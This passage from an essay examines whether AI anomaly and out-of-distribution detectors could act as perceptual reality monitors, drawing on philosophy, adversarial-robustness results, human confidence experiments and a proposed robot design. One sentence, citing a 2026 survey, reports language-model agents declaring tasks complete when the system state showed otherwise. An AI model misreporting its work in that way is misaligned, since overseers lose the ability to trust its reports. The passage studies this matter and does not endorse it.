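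Shea doesn't reject Proust's category of procedural metacognition, and later used it in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* to explain the feeling that a conclusion follows from its premises.

Figdor distinguishes prediction errors from representations more sharply, and names Shea's account as a target. On this view, prediction errors are evaluations, which have a different function and different standards from representations. Figdor starts from Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection to Skyrms's proposal: a receiver wants to know how the world probably is, not how far the probabilities have moved. Figdor replies that prediction errors don't describe the world (a δ of 2 is compatible with any reward) but are still useful because a system can use them to adjust.

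A reality tag seems to be an evaluation that can also be true or false. If a monitor tags noise as real, the person believes a face is there when it isn't, and the natural explanation is that the tag was false. Figdor could call it a bad evaluation instead. The difference may not matter much for the theory, provided that evaluations are judged by whether the percept reflects the world.

Peter Carruthers offers a different deflationary reading, in which signals of uncertainty are about the world and the task. A monkey that skips a difficult trial may be anxious about losing its reward, without representing anything about its own perception. Changing a hidden state while keeping the picture fixed would rule out the idea that the signal is about how hard the picture is, but not Carruthers's reading, because the chance of losing the reward also depends on the hidden state.

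The range of a signal's uses is better evidence of what it is about. A signal that led the monkey to skip one kind of trial could easily be about the reward. But if the same signal also made the monkey look again, ignore the percept when planning a route, and leave it out of memory, one task's reward would explain very little of that behavior. The use requirement specifies a general system of belief and action, so it also helps to show what the verdict is about.

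Others doubt that self-monitoring is enough for introspection. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* criticises a "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. The counterexample is a smart heating system whose thermostats communicate, adjust the rooms' temperatures and send updates to the owner's phone. Defenders could answer that thermostats have no mental states. The same mechanism could then count as introspection in one system and not in another, because the account doesn't require a system to represent its states as mental.

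The heating system is a weak analogy for a reality monitor because its readings are about rooms. A system that compared neighbouring thermostats and flagged a faulty one would be a closer analogy, because it would check its own readings. It would still not be introspecting in any ordinary sense. This is compatible with perceptual reality monitoring theory, in which the monitor works automatically and does not need to introspect.

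### An empirical test

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, observe that neuroscience has no unified framework for describing representations. An earlier review by an overlapping group, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, sets out four criteria that researchers already use. Applied to a score and the reliability of a classifier's states, they are:

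- **Sensitivity.** The score changes with reliability.
- **Specificity.** The score still changes with reliability when other features that usually accompany it, such as image quality, stay fixed.
- **Invariance.** The score doesn't change with irrelevant features when reliability stays fixed.
- **Functionality.** The score affects what the system does.

Each criterion is a matter of degree. Softmax confidence is sensitive, since it separates right answers from wrong ones well on familiar images. The OOD monitor for runway pictures was sensitive too, but it rejected every picture with heavy noise, including those the network had read correctly. Among pictures of equal quality, it did not predict errors, so it failed on specificity. The original Mahalanobis score does badly on invariance in networks where it depends heavily on the length of the feature vector. A score fails on functionality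 if nothing uses it.

The most demanding test combines specificity with functionality. Researchers show the same image many times, estimate the uncertainty from brain activity on each trial, and check whether the estimate still predicts behaviour. Walker and colleagues describe an example in which people judge the angle of a striped pattern. Researchers model how activity in the visual cortex varies with the angle, then use the model to infer a probability distribution over angles from the activity on each trial. The width of this distribution is the estimated uncertainty. Van Bergen and colleagues found that people's answers varied more when this uncertainty was greater. Attention might still explain such a result, because it can affect both brain activity and behaviour.

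Engineers can't run this test on an ordinary classifier, since the same image always produces the same score. They could run it on a classifier with dropout left on, by checking whether the score predicts which runs misclassify the image.

Even a signal that passed might not be a second-order state, because the width of the distribution is a feature of the same activity that represents the angle. A separate signal for uncertainty would concern the observer's own state, since uncertainty, as Walker and colleagues stress, is a property of an observer's belief and not of the world. Other researchers search the whole brain for activity that correlates with uncertainty, and often find it in prefrontal and parietal areas. Walker and colleagues suggest combining the methods by estimating uncertainty from the visual cortex and then looking for other regions that track it without representing the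 angle. Such a region would fit Michel's idea of a monitor that refers to a percept without copying it, though being uncertain about a pattern's angle is different from judging whether the pattern is real.

### A pointer or a bare number

Michel's monitor attaches a pointer to its verdict, but in Butlin and colleagues' design each second-order network produces only a probability, without a pointer. The probability concerns a particular layer because the network is connected only to that layer.

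Connecting a detector to only one network is a reasonable way to fix which network its score refers to. Zakharova, drawing on work by the philosopher Boyle, notes that people who feel their arm move don't have to work out whose arm it is, because that sense informs them only about their own body. Zakharova contrasts this with an experiment in which a language model guessed its own temperature setting from text it had written. The model could have made the same guess from another model's text, so it could be wrong about whose setting it was judging. A Mahalanobis detector connected to one network can't be wrong about which network it is measuring.

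Context can also determine what a number refers to. A δ of 2 could correct any estimate, but the learning rule applies it to the action just taken. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted objects by shape or by colour, and the same neural signal tracked uncertainty about whichever feature was relevant to the current task.

A single score for a whole layer is not enough when the layer represents several objects. Suppose a layer represents a real cup and a face produced by noise, and its monitor outputs 0.5. The monitor might output the same score for a real face and an imaginary cup. Butlin and colleagues propose that later processing should multiply the weight of each percept by its "real" tag. A single tag of 0.5 would halve the weights of both the cup and the face, so the system would treat them as equally likely to be real.

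In principle, a single number could represent whether each object is real, using one digit per object. For example, 0.10 could mean that a cup is real and a face is not, and 0.01 could mean the reverse. But any system using the number would have to decode the digits, and a detector's threshold keeps only whether the number is high or low.

A more practical solution is to score each location separately, as second networks that judge every pixel do. Each score then refers to whatever is represented at its location. This works for a cup on the left and a phantom face on the right, but not when someone imagines a couch exactly where they see a rug, because the two representations share a location and only the rug should be tagged "real".

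Pointers are more flexible because a monitor can direct them at different states, but they still depend on how the system separates those states. In Michel's robot, if red and blue surfaces produce similar enough signals, the monitor points to the same address for both, and the robot forms the same belief about either colour.

The two designs also make different predictions. If two percepts are equally reliable but have different addresses, a pointer should differ between them, whereas a bare reliability score should be the same. Michel expects prefrontal activity to reveal whether someone is conscious of a stimulus, but not necessarily what the stimulus is, and either design would fit that.

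### Whose use gives the number its content?

If what a score represents depends partly on how it is used, it matters who uses it. A hospital might take a high Mahalanobis score to mean that the image is odd, and repeat the scan. A data team might take the same score to mean that the scan is new, and add it to the next training set. A doctor might take it to mean that the model's diagnosis is probably wrong, and ignore the diagnosis. In each case, people outside the system give the score its meaning. In Lau's theory, the verdict has to guide the system's own beliefs and actions, so a doctor's response to an alarm doesn't meet the use requirement for the model.

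Training can give a score a function before anyone uses it, but the score may mean something different in use. Gummadi and colleagues' second network is trained so that a high output means "this label is wrong", but when the network is used to find unfamiliar objects, the same output means "this object is new".

A robot could use the score to decide whether to look again, without a person interpreting it. But looking again makes sense for both a strange object and a phantom one. The robot's behaviour would begin to settle the question only if it then treated the two differently, for instance by learning the strange object's appearance and discarding the phantom.

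## When detectors and human reality monitors are fooled

An attacker can make an anomaly detector wrong almost every time, but experimenters can also mislead people about what is real. Being fooled therefore doesn't by itself rule out a detector as a reality monitor, and a comparison has to look at how detectors and people each go wrong.

### Small changes that reverse a detector's verdict

An adversarial change is an alteration to an input that is designed to mislead a model and is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers cap its size, for small images usually at 8/255, so that no colour value moves by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker can use the change to make an unfamiliar image score as familiar, or the reverse.

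Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested attacks in both directions on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images.

| Score | Largest change | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 2/255 | 0.684 | 0.578 |
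| | 8/255 | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| Energy | 2/255 | 0.723 | 0.552 |
| | 8/255 | 0.208 | 0.032 |
| Softmax confidence with their defence | 2/255 | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.527 |

An AUROC of 0.038 is far worse than guessing. It means the detector rated an altered unfamiliar image as more familiar than a genuinely familiar one about 96% of the time.

The defence scores 25 copies of each image, each with random noise added, and takes the median. It then adds a bonus for high-scoring images whose scores vary little across copies, on the theory that scores for unfamiliar images are less stable. The theory held on CIFAR-10, where stability alone gave an AUROC of 0.70. On ImageNet, stability alone gave 0.38, so scores for familiar images were usually less stable, and the full method was only slightly better than the median alone.

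Protecting detectors against attack also makes them less accurate on unaltered images. With a small amount of added noise, one version of the defence had an AUROC of 0.91 on unaltered images and 0.19 under the strongest attack on unfamiliar images. With ten times as much noise, the AUROC fell to 0.59 on unaltered images and rose to 0.50 under the attack.

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, which is harder on a detector. When the task was to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the attack lowered the performance of softmax confidence from 0.879 to 0, of the Mahalanobis score from 0.885 to 0.043, and of their own detector, AROS, only from 0.882 to 0.801. AROS treats an image's features as the starting point of a process that runs until it settles. Training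 gives the process one resting point for familiar images and another for unfamiliar ones, so small disturbances tend to die away. Over 15 pairs of image sets, AROS averaged 0.740 under attack, and the next best detector averaged 0.444.

Ordinary noise also impaired detection. When Mirzaei and Mathis added random noise to all the images, none of eight earlier detectors scored much above 0.6 on the same CIFAR task, while AROS scored 0.843.

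Newer results are less dramatic but show the same weakness. In the October 2026 tests of *TriScore*, which used several attacks, the detector's AUROC stayed at or above 0.62 with all four classifiers, while every rival's fell below that with at least one. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that an attack twice the usual size cut the defense's AUROC by 6.72% but doubled its FPR95. Average performance can therefore remain good even when errors rise sharply at the threshold engineers use.

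### What a certificate guarantees

Surviving known attacks doesn't prove that a detector would survive a better one. Certified detectors come with a mathematical guarantee that covers every change up to a stated size. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) defines the quantity that such a guarantee is about. Let h be the detector's confidence that an input is familiar, x a random familiar input and z a random unfamiliar one. The worst-case AUROC is

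$$\Pr\Big(h(x) > \max_{\lVert \tilde z - z\rVert \le \varepsilon} h(\tilde z)\Big)$$

which is the probability that the familiar input still scores higher after an attacker has made the best possible change to the unfamiliar one. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, but a program can compute a number that the maximum can't exceed. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.9 and an unfamiliar one scores 0.4. If the program proves that no permitted change can lift the second image above 0.7, the pair counts as safe. If it can prove only a limit of 0.95, the pair doesn't count, even if no real attack would get past 0.6. The guaranteed AUROC is therefore a cautious estimate.

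*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trained classifiers to lower this limit on a sample of unfamiliar images, with almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. A classifier of handwritten digits separated letters from digits very well without having seen any letters in training. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combined a certified discriminator with an ordinary classifier and reported almost no loss in accuracy or in normal detection. The combined model also keeps confidence from rising towards 100% far from the training data.

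*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) judged that the protection from certified defences could not compete at 8/255 with that from networks trained on adversarial examples, although those networks have no guarantee. The certification formula also assumes that the attacker alters only unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that a familiar image can't be made to look strange. A certified detector's score still measures only novelty.

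### Noise that makes people more confident

The closest human counterpart to an attack on a monitor is an experiment that disturbs the brain's signals. Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2012), in *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy*, used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse briefly disrupts activity in the cortex beneath it. Participants saw a small tilted bar for 33 milliseconds, said whether it leaned left or right, and reported high or low confidence. The researchers delivered a pulse 100 milliseconds after the bar appeared, to the visual cortex in half of the blocks and to the top of the head, as a control, in the other half. The pulse was too weak to make anyone see flashes of light.

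Stimulating the visual cortex lowered d′ in all six participants by an average of 0.16, which meant about 2.5% fewer right answers. Yet confidence rose in five of them and stayed the same in the sixth. None of them noticed any difference in how the bars looked.

In the best of the five models that Rahnev and colleagues compared, the pulse made the internal evidence about 12% more variable while people kept using the same cutoffs. A calculation shows why that would raise confidence. Suppose the evidence averages +1 for right-leaning bars and −1 for left-leaning ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and a person reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1.5 from zero.

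| | Right answers | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 84% | 31% |
| 12% more noise, same cutoff | 81% | 34% |
| 12% more noise, corrected cutoff | 81% | 22% |

The extra noise pushes more trials past the cutoff. Evidence of 1.5 used to give a 95% chance of being right, but with the extra noise that takes evidence of 1.88. Someone who knew about the noise would raise the cutoff to 1.88 and become less confident.

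Six people is a small sample, and the noise was inferred from their answers. Other TMS studies, mostly with stronger pulses, found that confidence fell along with accuracy, perhaps because people noticed the disruption and adjusted. But a later experiment without TMS supports the explanation. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, showed people and monkeys a field of moving dots and made the strength of the motion fluctuate from frame to frame. Recordings from motion-sensitive neurons in macaques confirmed that this mainly made the neurons' responses more variable and hardly changed the average difference between opposing groups. The noisier displays led to faster and more confident decisions, although accuracy barely changed.

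### Other mistaken assumptions

Michel attributes the TMS result to the pulse making the monitor's assumptions about noise wrong. The monitor may also fail to account for moment-to-moment changes in the excitability of visual cortex. When excitability is high just before a stimulus is due, people are more likely to report a stimulus that isn't there. They also report clearer vision and higher confidence when telling two stimuli apart, but they are no more accurate.

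The same reasoning could explain blindsight, as Lau first proposed in 2008. Damage to the visual cortex lowers all activity there, including the background noise. Suppose the noise averaged 10 units before the damage and a visible object raised activity to 20, so the monitor learned to accept anything above 15. After the damage, the noise averages 4 and an object raises activity to 10. The object still stands out from the noise, so the person can use the signal to guess well. But 10 is below the old cutoff, so the monitor rejects the signal and the person reports seeing nothing. On this account, the monitor works normally but uses an outdated estimate of the noise.

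The visual periphery is a weaker case. Michel cites studies in which people were overconfident about what they saw at the edge of vision, as they would be if the monitor underestimated the noise there. In a 2026 review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev finds good evidence that people are more willing to report a stimulus in the periphery, but mixed evidence about their confidence. One study found that confidence tracked accuracy between 10 and 40 degrees from the centre of gaze, another found underconfidence, and the most recent found that people were overconfident when judging types of scene.

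Monitors can also reject real things. A contact lens with a tiny projector can hold an image still on the retina however the eye moves, and the image usually fades from view. In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc vanishes while a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it. Michel suggests that the monitor discards both because they behave like faults in the eye. External objects don't normally follow the gaze, and a blind spot caused by retinal damage stays still while the scene moves. These assumptions would also be wrong, but they concern how real objects behave, not the level of noise.

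### Mistaking imagination for perception

In 1910, Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects on a screen while she secretly projected faint pictures of those objects. Many mistook the pictures for their own mental images. In 2023, Dijkstra and Fleming reported the opposite mistake, which matters more to the theory. People were more likely to say that a faint pattern was on the screen when they were imagining the same pattern.

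Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, asked whether people could tell when this was happening. Participants in two experiments (102 in the first, 111 in the second) looked for a striped pattern in flickering noise while imagining the same pattern, one at right angles to it, or nothing. After each answer, they rated their confidence.

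Imagining the same pattern made people more willing to report it. Their criterion (lower means more willing to say "present") fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second. Sensitivity did not change reliably. For someone with a d′ of 2.6, we calculate that the first shift would raise correct reports from about 86% to 90% and false alarms from about 6% to 10%. Imagining the other pattern didn't produce this shift, so imagery in general wasn't the cause.

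People who knew about the effect could have discounted it by giving lower confidence when they said "present". Instead, the cutoffs for high confidence moved along with the criterion. In the second experiment, confidence in "present" answers rose from 51 to 54 on a 100-point scale. (The rise in the first experiment was not statistically significant.)

Yet many participants knew that imagining the same pattern had affected them. At the end of the second experiment, participants rated this effect on a scale where 50 meant no effect, and the average was 68. That general knowledge did not correlate with any correction on individual trials. This resembles the magic show, where knowing about the trick doesn't change how it looks. The theory predicts this result if other beliefs can't cancel the monitor's output.

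### Does being fooled disqualify a detector?

A detector's being fooled doesn't show that it isn't a reality monitor, because human reality monitors can be fooled too. A weak magnetic pulse or a little imagining is enough to mislead people.

The argument also relies on a mistaken view of error. A device can misrepresent something only if it has the function of representing it. A thermometer that reads 12 at three o'clock isn't wrong about the time, because its function is to measure temperature. So an error can't show that the function is missing, but it can't show that the device has the function of a reality monitor either. When a novelty detector misses an altered picture of a house number, it has failed at detecting novelty, which may be its only function.

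The sizes of detector and human failures are hard to compare. An attacker who knows a network's weights can search for the most damaging change to each image, and this can push a detector's AUROC close to 0. Nobody can search a human brain in that way, so the few extra false alarms people make in existing experiments don't show how badly they would do against such an attacker.

Altered images are also a poor test of reality monitoring. The altered pixels come in through the camera, so the features they produce have an external cause, even if misleading. The nearest human equivalent is an illusion such as the Müller-Lyer lines, which a working human reality monitor classifies as real. An experiment equivalent to the TMS one would add noise to a network's hidden layer while keeping the image the same.

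### Outdated assumptions, or no tracking at all

A better argument is based on the kinds of error that humans and detectors make. Human errors seem to come from a monitor that usually tracks the reliability of perception but goes wrong when conditions break one of its assumptions. A detector's errors may instead show that its score never tracked reliability and only happened to correlate with it on the images engineers tried.

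Some detectors fail to track a classifier's errors even when nobody is attacking them. Krumpl and colleagues found that one called GRAM separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.897, whether or not the classifier had labelled the familiar images correctly. But it scored 0.500, the same as guessing, at telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

Softmax confidence, by contrast, separates right answers from wrong ones on familiar images but breaks down when the inputs change, which looks more like an outdated assumption. Rahnev and colleagues' model makes the comparison closer still, because in that model confidence depends on the same evidence as the answer and on a fixed cutoff. This produces the errors you would expect from assuming a constant level of noise, but nothing in the model has to represent the noise. The two-line program that reports the size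 of its evidence as its confidence would make the same mistake. A 2024 paper by Shekhar and Rahnev reports human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. So the pattern of errors in people doesn't by itself show that they have a monitor with a wrong estimate.

The argument therefore counts only against particular detectors, and only after someone has tested what their scores track when nobody is attacking them. Running a classifier repeatedly with dropout left on would help test this, by showing whether a detector's score drops on the runs where the noise spoils the representation. If it doesn't, the score was never tracking that kind of reliability. If it does, but the score fails under a new kind of noise, the detector relies on an assumption that no longer holds.

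Learning would provide further evidence, because a reality monitor and a novelty detector should adjust in opposite directions. Suppose the noise in one feature permanently doubles, from a standard deviation of 1 to 2, and both devices learn the new level. A signal of 3 falls from 3 to 1.5 times the noise standard deviation, so the monitor should be less likely to classify it as real. Before the change, a Mahalanobis detector centred on 0 would have scored this signal 3² = 9, above the 95% threshold of 3.84 for a single feature. Refitted to the noisier states, the detector scores it (3/2)² = 2.25 and classifies it as normal.

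The blindsight account likewise predicts that people with blindsight should regain some of the missing experience if their monitor could learn the lower level of noise, even if the signals from the damaged cortex didn't improve. Better guessing alone wouldn't confirm this, since they can already guess well.

Becoming more cautious after noise increases isn't sufficient evidence of a monitor either. Refitting a classifier's temperature on noisy runs would also lower its confidence, but it would do so on good runs as well as bad ones, because the same temperature applies to every input.

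## What would have to be added to a detector

A table-clearing robot might use a neural network to turn each camera picture into features, and a Mahalanobis detector to stop the robot if those features are too far from those of the training pictures. The robot has no internally generated percepts for the detector to catch. The detector measures only how typical the features are, gives one score for the whole scene, and can only stop the motors. Engineers could change all of this with existing techniques and test each change separately.

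### Perceptual states with more than one cause

The robot first needs some perceptual states that don't come from the camera. Engineers could leave random noise on in the hidden layers and add feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones, so that the robot could produce the features of a cup when no cup is in view.

Planning is easier if the robot can use what it knows about real cups to reason about imaginary ones. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025), which concerns a general blueprint for human-like minds, says that an agent's knowledge must apply to the states it imagines, and that something must also distinguish those states from reality. If engineers kept imagined states in a separate store, the robot would never confuse them with seen ones, but it might have to learn about cups twice. Separate stores also wouldn't help with noise,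 because engineers can't choose which states it affects.

To test the sources requirement, researchers could point the camera at an empty table and have the robot generate a representation of a cup. A decoder trained only on seen cups should then detect one. If it doesn't, generated states differ in kind from seen ones, and the robot has little need for a monitor. If it does, the Mahalanobis detector will probably classify the generated cup as in-distribution, because its features are typical of cups.

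### A verdict about reliability

The next change is to replace the distance formula with a second network that reads the hidden layers and estimates how much to rely on the current state. Its training labels are easy to get in a laboratory, where engineers know what is on the table and when they have added noise or run the generator.

The training labels should record whether a state matches the scene, because the tracking requirement concerns reliability. Suppose steam hides half of a cup and the feedback connections fill in the rest. The resulting state is a good guide to what is on the table, but a network trained to detect any internal contribution would reject it because it is partly generated. Noise will sometimes produce a state representing a cup when a cup is really there, but such coincidences should be too rare to affect training much.

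The mix of training examples matters too, as it does for the discriminator in a GAN. If engineers disturb half of the training runs but only one run in a hundred goes wrong in normal use, a state with a verdict of 0.2 actually has a 96% chance of being sound. Without a correction for this difference, the robot would reject many things that were really there.

Researchers could test the second network by showing the robot one picture hundreds of times with the noise switched on. The verdict should be lower on the runs that the noise spoiled. Since the picture never changes, success would be evidence for the object requirement as well as for tracking. The verdict should also stay high for a garlic press that the robot sees clearly but has never seen before.

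### A tag for each percept

To meet the reference requirement, the first network could assign each object to a slot, and the monitor could output a verdict for each slot. The slot number would then serve as the pointer.

The test is to show the robot a real cup while it generates a bowl, then a real bowl while it generates a cup. The detector should give the generated object the low verdict both times. Researchers should repeat the test with the generated object in the same place as the real one, to check that the tags belong to percepts and not to regions of the picture.

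The theory gives engineers little guidance on how finely to divide a scene. In a review of Lau's *In Consciousness We Trust* that shares the book's title, Phillips and Brown find it unclear whether the monitor tags single neurons, groups of neurons, one level of the visual hierarchy or all of it. If someone looks at a grey couch and imagines it green, the shape comes from the world and the colour from imagination, so a single tag for the couch would be wrong about one of them. Separate tags for shape and colour would avoid this, but the system would have to keep track of which colour goes with which shape.

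### Beliefs and actions that rely on the tags

The robot now has reality tags, but nothing uses them. Butlin and colleagues suggest connecting them to a reasoning system with a method based on the attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind large language models. The reasoning system produces a query, a list of numbers that represents the information it currently needs. Each percept has a key that represents what kind of thing it is. Percepts whose keys match the query well get larger attention weights, and so more influence on what the system computes next. Butlin and colleagues would multiply each match score by the percept's reality tag.

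If a is a percept's ordinary attention weight and r is its tag, its new weight is

$$w_i = \frac{a_i r_i}{\sum_j a_j r_j}$$

Suppose the robot is looking for something to pick up. A phantom cup has a weight of 0.6 and a tag of 0.1, while a real bowl has a weight of 0.4 and a tag of 0.9. Multiplying each weight by its tag gives 0.06 for the cup and 0.36 for the bowl. Dividing by their sum, 0.42, gives new weights of about 0.14 and 0.86. The cup had more influence than the bowl before tagging and has a sixth as much afterward.

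Engineers would have to multiply by the tags after the transformer has converted its raw match scores into positive weights, because raw scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative number by 0.1 makes it larger. For example, raw scores of −2 for the cup and −2.405 for the bowl give weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If engineers multiplied these raw scores by the tags, the phantom cup's weight would rise from 0.6 to about 0.88.

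The formula also fails when none of the percepts is real. If the cup and the bowl are both phantoms with tags of 0.1, their weights go back to 0.6 and 0.4, as if the robot had no monitor. Engineers could skip the division and assign the missing weight, here 0.9, to a "nothing there" entry. Or they could use a threshold to exclude every percept with a low tag, an option that Butlin and colleagues also allow.

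Reasoning can't change a tag, because the reasoning system receives the tagged percepts as input and has no connection for altering the tags. Suppose a fault gives a phantom cup a tag of 0.9, and an engineer tells the robot that no cup is there. The robot can store this as a belief, conclude that the table is empty and decide not to reach. It can also change its query and attend to something else. But whenever it looks for cups again, the phantom will push it towards concluding that there is one. The magic show works in much the same way, whereas Gemma's verdicts on injected thoughts depended heavily on one sentence in the prompt.

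Complete isolation would make the monitor worse, though, because it can't use voluntary control as a cue unless it receives some signal when the robot is trying to imagine something. Engineers could send it a copy of the command that goes to the generator, without giving it access to the robot's beliefs. Even then, a robot that learned to issue the command at the right moment might be able to get the monitor to classify a real percept as imagined.

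Low tags shouldn't block imagined percepts entirely, either. A robot deciding where to put a cup has to reason about a cup that isn't there yet. It could ignore the tags when planning, as long as it still used them when forming beliefs about the table.

An ordinary alarm does far less than this. It can stop the motors or call a person, but neither response makes the robot doubt the phantom cup any more than before. If the motors stop, the robot may reach for the cup again when it restarts. For a verdict to be stubborn in the theory's sense, the robot must have other beliefs that could conflict with it, as well as being unable to overrule it.

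To test the use requirement, researchers could train the robot to rely on the tags while clearing tables, then ask it to count the crockery, map the room and plan a route between the tables. The robot should ignore the phantom in all three tasks without separate training for each. The planning task matters because Butlin and colleagues think reasoning about how to achieve goals is plausibly necessary for belief, and may be sufficient in this context.

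*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that monitoring signals in current language models often don't regulate what the models do. It describes agents that reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed they weren't. Some designers therefore add a separate monitor that triggers corrections. There is better evidence for monitoring itself. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a causal link between models' internal beliefs and what the models say about those beliefs. It describes an experiment that inserted a hidden state encoding a contrary belief while leaving the text unchanged. But the experiment tested beliefs, and the robot's monitor has to judge percepts.

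### Kawato and Cortese's network

The most detailed proposal for connecting a monitor to action comes from Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*. Their cognitive reality monitoring network is a model of the brain made up of many modules, such as modules for different senses and levels of abstraction. In a sensory module, an inference model works upwards from the data to an estimate x, and a generative model works downwards from more abstract representations to an estimate x̂ of the same thing. If the module suits the situation, the two should agree. Each module also predicts rewards, with an error δ. Its total error is

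$$e_i^2=\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2+w\,\delta_i^2$$

where w sets the importance of reward. A network in the prefrontal cortex compares the modules and gives each a responsibility signal:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{e^{-e_i^2/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j^2/\sigma^2}}$$

At high levels of the hierarchy, the model also multiplies this by a learned prior. Modules with high responsibility have more control over perception, action and learning. Kawato and Cortese propose that consciousness depends on the entropy of the signals, S = −Σλ ln λ. When one module dominates, the entropy is low and the agent is conscious of what that module represents.

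This comes much closer than an alarm to meeting the use requirement, and each signal refers to a particular module. Kawato and Cortese also see an advantage over generative adversarial networks, whose discriminators need examples labelled as real or generated. They argue that assuming the brain has such labels would be like assuming it contains a little person who already knows which activity is real. Their network instead learns from mismatches and rewards.

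But a responsibility signal identifies the best module available, which may still be unreliable, so it isn't quite a reality tag. Take three modules with squared errors of 1, 4 and 4, and let σ be 1. The best module gets a responsibility of 0.91, and the entropy is 0.37. Errors of 11, 14 and 14 give exactly the same results, although every module now fits badly. The signals also have to add up to 1, so two equally good modules get at most 0.5 each, whereas a reality monitor should be able to tag a cup and a bowl as real at the same time. And if the robot generated a cup coherently at several levels, the upward and downward estimates might agree, leaving no mismatch to show that the cup isn't real.

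The experimental support is indirect. In a study by Cortese and colleagues, people chose between actions whose rewards depended on a pattern in their own brain activity that they didn't know about. They still learned to choose well within several hundred trials, and those who were better at judging the accuracy of their own perceptual decisions learned more effectively. This fits the model, but other models could also explain it. Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, acknowledge that researchers generally can't observe the paired models directly and don't know the boundaries between modules. They propose simulating the network on a task, calculating its responsibility signals and entropy on each trial, and looking for matching patterns in brain scans.

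### Agents built for ablation tests

Phua built working agents with a monitor, the self-model, that researchers can remove. As described earlier, switching it off ruined an agent's confidence ratings but hardly affected its accuracy at reporting which cue it had seen. Phua had the agent choose its answer directly from a shared workspace so that removing the self-model would leave accuracy intact. The self-model's output therefore determined whether the agent placed a bet, but didn't affect what it took to be true. The agent bet when its confidence was above 0.5, winning or losing a point, and declined when it was lower.

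In another test, Phua disabled the workspace and left the self-model on. Confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones (the type-2 AUROC was 0.49), and the share of bets the agent declined rose from 4% to 14%. The self-model didn't become highly confident when it had nothing to monitor, but a good monitor would presumably have declined most of the bets.

In agents with a workspace but no self-model, internal noise at about 4% of the size of the signal cut accuracy to 75%. Agents built and trained with a self-model stayed above 80% accuracy at 50% noise, although in a smaller pilot two of five fell below 75% at much lower noise. The protection remained when Phua switched the self-model off, so it can't have come from the self-model rejecting bad states as they arose.

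### A decisive comparison

Researchers could run a more direct test on the table-clearing robot. They would show it the same picture with and without internal noise, then produce the same internal state with and without a real object.

For the second part, researchers could record the features in one slot while the robot looks at a cup, then write them back into that slot when the table is empty. A detector that reads only that slot must give the same score both times, but a monitor that also reads the earlier layers could detect that those layers still represent an empty table. If researchers restored every layer and every other cue, no monitor could distinguish the two cases, so failure would be uninformative. They should start with most of the cues intact and remove them one at a time.

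| On the table | Inside the robot | Mahalanobis detector | Reality monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | No disturbance | Accepts | Tags as real |
| Cup | Noise produces typical bowl features | Accepts | Withholds the tag |
| Nothing | Researchers replay the cup's features | Accepts | Withholds the tag |
| Unfamiliar garlic press | No disturbance | Flags | Tags as real |

Michel cites a 2022 study by Tanigawa and colleagues that provides some evidence of a similar difference in the brain. Seen and remembered items had similar representations in the visual cortex but were accompanied by different patterns of oscillation in the lateral prefrontal cortex. A monitor would need this kind of signal, although the result doesn't establish that people's beliefs depend on it.

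The robot must not be able to pass by consulting a record of what it generated. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged whether a word was their own or one they had been shown. They were right about their own words every time, but only because those words were still in the conversation when they answered. A log of commands to the generator would give the robot the same shortcut. Phantoms caused by noise or by involuntary expectation avoid this problem because no command produces them, so they wouldn't appear in the log.

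Researchers should also test how the tags affect the robot's behaviour. If they fix every tag at 1, the robot should start reaching for phantoms and adding them to its map, while recognising real objects as well as before. If they fix every tag at 0 and let a separate output read the untagged features, the robot might still name a cup correctly when forced to guess, but it shouldn't act on the cup spontaneously. That would resemble blindsight more closely than an agent that only bets badly.

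### Could so simple a robot be conscious?

A robot that passed all these tests might still be quite simple, and many people will doubt that it could be conscious. Doerig and colleagues raise a version of this objection, arguing that if any two-stage computation counts as higher-order, then a tiny network could be conscious. In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau reply that a monitor has to separate internally generated activity from activity with an external cause, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, it has to send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions, which a few connected units can't do.

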